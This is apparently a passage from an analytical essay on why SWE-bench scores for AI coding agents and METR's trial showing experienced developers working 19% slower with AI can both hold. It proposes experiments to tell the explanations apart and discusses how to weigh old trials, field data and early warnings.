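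These results do bear on a broader claim from mid-2025, when Marcus seriously doubted that large language models would ever provide the basis for the agents people need. That claim has no end date, and a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year is evidence against it. The evidence is not decisive, because an agent that still fails on most projects is far from reliable.

### Half the benchmark, but slower developers

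In early 2025 the best models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on their own, according to METR. In METR's trial during the same months, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. METR has suggested several ways both results could be right.

**Patches that pass tests may need more work.** METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the agent's patches mergeable, including both patches that passed the tests and patches that failed. The original programmers had taken about 78 minutes per task.

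Starting from the agent's patch would therefore save time if describing the task, waiting and reading the result took less than 36 minutes. Those steps would have to take 51 minutes for the work to take 19 per cent longer, or about 93 minutes in total. In the trial's recordings, waiting for AI and reviewing its output took about 13 per cent of the time. That would be only 12 of the 93 minutes, so unfinished patches probably don't explain all of the slowdown.

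The comparison is rough, partly because developers in the trial did not always hand whole tasks to an agent. The 42-minute estimate could also be too low, because METR's staff had the finished human fix to compare with, whereas developers in the trial had to work out what was wrong without one.

The trial's tasks were longer, taking an average of two hours, while only 45 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would take a programmer more than an hour. The projects themselves don't seem to have been unusually hard for AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 per cent of its runs on the 18 tasks, and it succeeded about half the time on METR's own benchmark tasks that took a person an hour. METR considers this substantial evidence that the core of the work was no harder. But METR had picked tasks with thorough tests, starting with the shortest, and these may have been clearer than most.

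**The developers were already fast.** An agent gets credit on a benchmark for any correct fix, however quickly an expert could have written it. In the trial, AI had to improve on the speed of developers who had worked on their project for five years on average.

**People may not have got the most out of the models.** Becker and colleagues note that the developers had the models generate relatively little text, and that other techniques might have made the AI more reliable. The researchers could not tell whether this contributed to the slowdown. Earlier studies that found gains also used the models sparingly.

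The trial could have caused some of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues cannot rule this out completely, but they think it is unlikely to be the main reason because the result held up under many analyses.

METR's own conclusion is modest. In its view, the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown perhaps slightly less surprising. New experiments could separate the explanations:

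| If this is the main cause | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Patches need more work | Experts save time once agents revise their patches until a maintainer would accept them |
| Tasks are too long | AI saves experts time on 15-minute tasks but not on two-hour ones |
| Experts are already fast | Newcomers to a project save time on the same tasks that experts do more slowly |
| Developers get too little out of the models | Developers save time when they receive patches from an agent that had a large budget |
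| The trial's procedure | A new trial with the same models but less recording and time-tracking finds no slowdown |

METR has suggested a study like the one in the first row, which would compare how long agents and people take to finish a patch when both can respond to reviews. The claim in the last row may now be impossible to test if the companies no longer offer the models from early 2025.

Until someone runs such experiments, it is a mistake to use either result to dismiss the other. The benchmark score shows that agents could often write a working fix for a short, well-described bug, while the trial shows that access to AI did not save a group of experts time on longer tasks.

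### How old the evidence is

The most careful evidence is often about the oldest models. Researchers need months to recruit people, run a trial and analyse it, but a company can publish a demonstration before a model is on sale. For example, Bun's creator used Claude Fable 5 before its release, while the best-known measurement of how AI affects experienced developers is still METR's trial of early-2025 tools.

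Different kinds of evidence can also seem to conflict because they were collected at different times. METR points out that, apart from its own two trials, most of the relevant experiments on productivity used data from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. Surveys usually report larger gains than experiments. Some of that difference may be exaggeration, but some may come from better tools. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that both asked people for their impressions and measured the same people's productivity.

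Assuming that AI has improved at a steady rate is an unreliable way to update an old trial. METR's time horizon grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than five. Neither can be converted into minutes saved, because a longer horizon does not make an agent's work correspondingly quicker to check.

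An old trial can refute a claim about the period when it was run, but it is weak evidence against a claim about a model released 18 months later. A demonstration of the newer model is also weak evidence about how much time it saves people.

Researchers could shorten the delay by repeating the cheaper parts of a study. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 patches on existing tasks, and a similar panel could review a smaller sample after each major model release. These reviews would show whether the problems that slowed developers in an earlier trial were still there, though they would not measure uplift.

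### Whether only field results should count

Some people conclude that only field results should count. Their strongest reason is that developers can train on almost anything a computer can grade. METR (2026) explains that evaluators who wanted tasks that don't overstate real-world ability at all would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than AI companies do, which is hard. Results from firms also include work that tests leave out, such as reviewing code and fixing what breaks.

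Field results still need interpretation, though. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 Faros AI had records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. This could be called a success or a failure, depending on whether one looks only at individual output or only at incidents. The records also can't be used to separate what agents can do from how well firms use them.

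Waiting for field results is also a problem when the outcome is harmful. If Apple had refused to believe that agents could submit apps until thousands of spam apps arrived, it would have had excellent evidence, but too late to prevent the first wave. Kapoor and colleagues argue that new abilities take time to spread, and that early evaluations give companies and governments more of that time to prepare.

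How much evidence someone needs depends on what they plan to do with it. A precaution is worth taking if

chance that it is needed × loss it would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose an app store could avoid a $5 million loss from a wave of spam by spending $100,000 on better checks. The checks are worthwhile if the chance of such a wave is above 2 per cent, and one well-documented success by an agent may be enough to justify that estimate. A firm that wants to replace its support team with an agent needs far stronger evidence, because it will lose money and customers if the agent is unreliable, and rehiring people takes time.

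Early warnings can also be false alarms. Evaluators choose which abilities to test and tend to publish striking successes. An organisation that reacted to every warning would spend a great deal on threats that never arrived. Evaluators could reduce this problem by predicting what will happen in the field and by when, then publishing how often they were right. For example, the warning to Apple implies that agents will soon submit large numbers of apps with little human help, which Apple is well placed to check.
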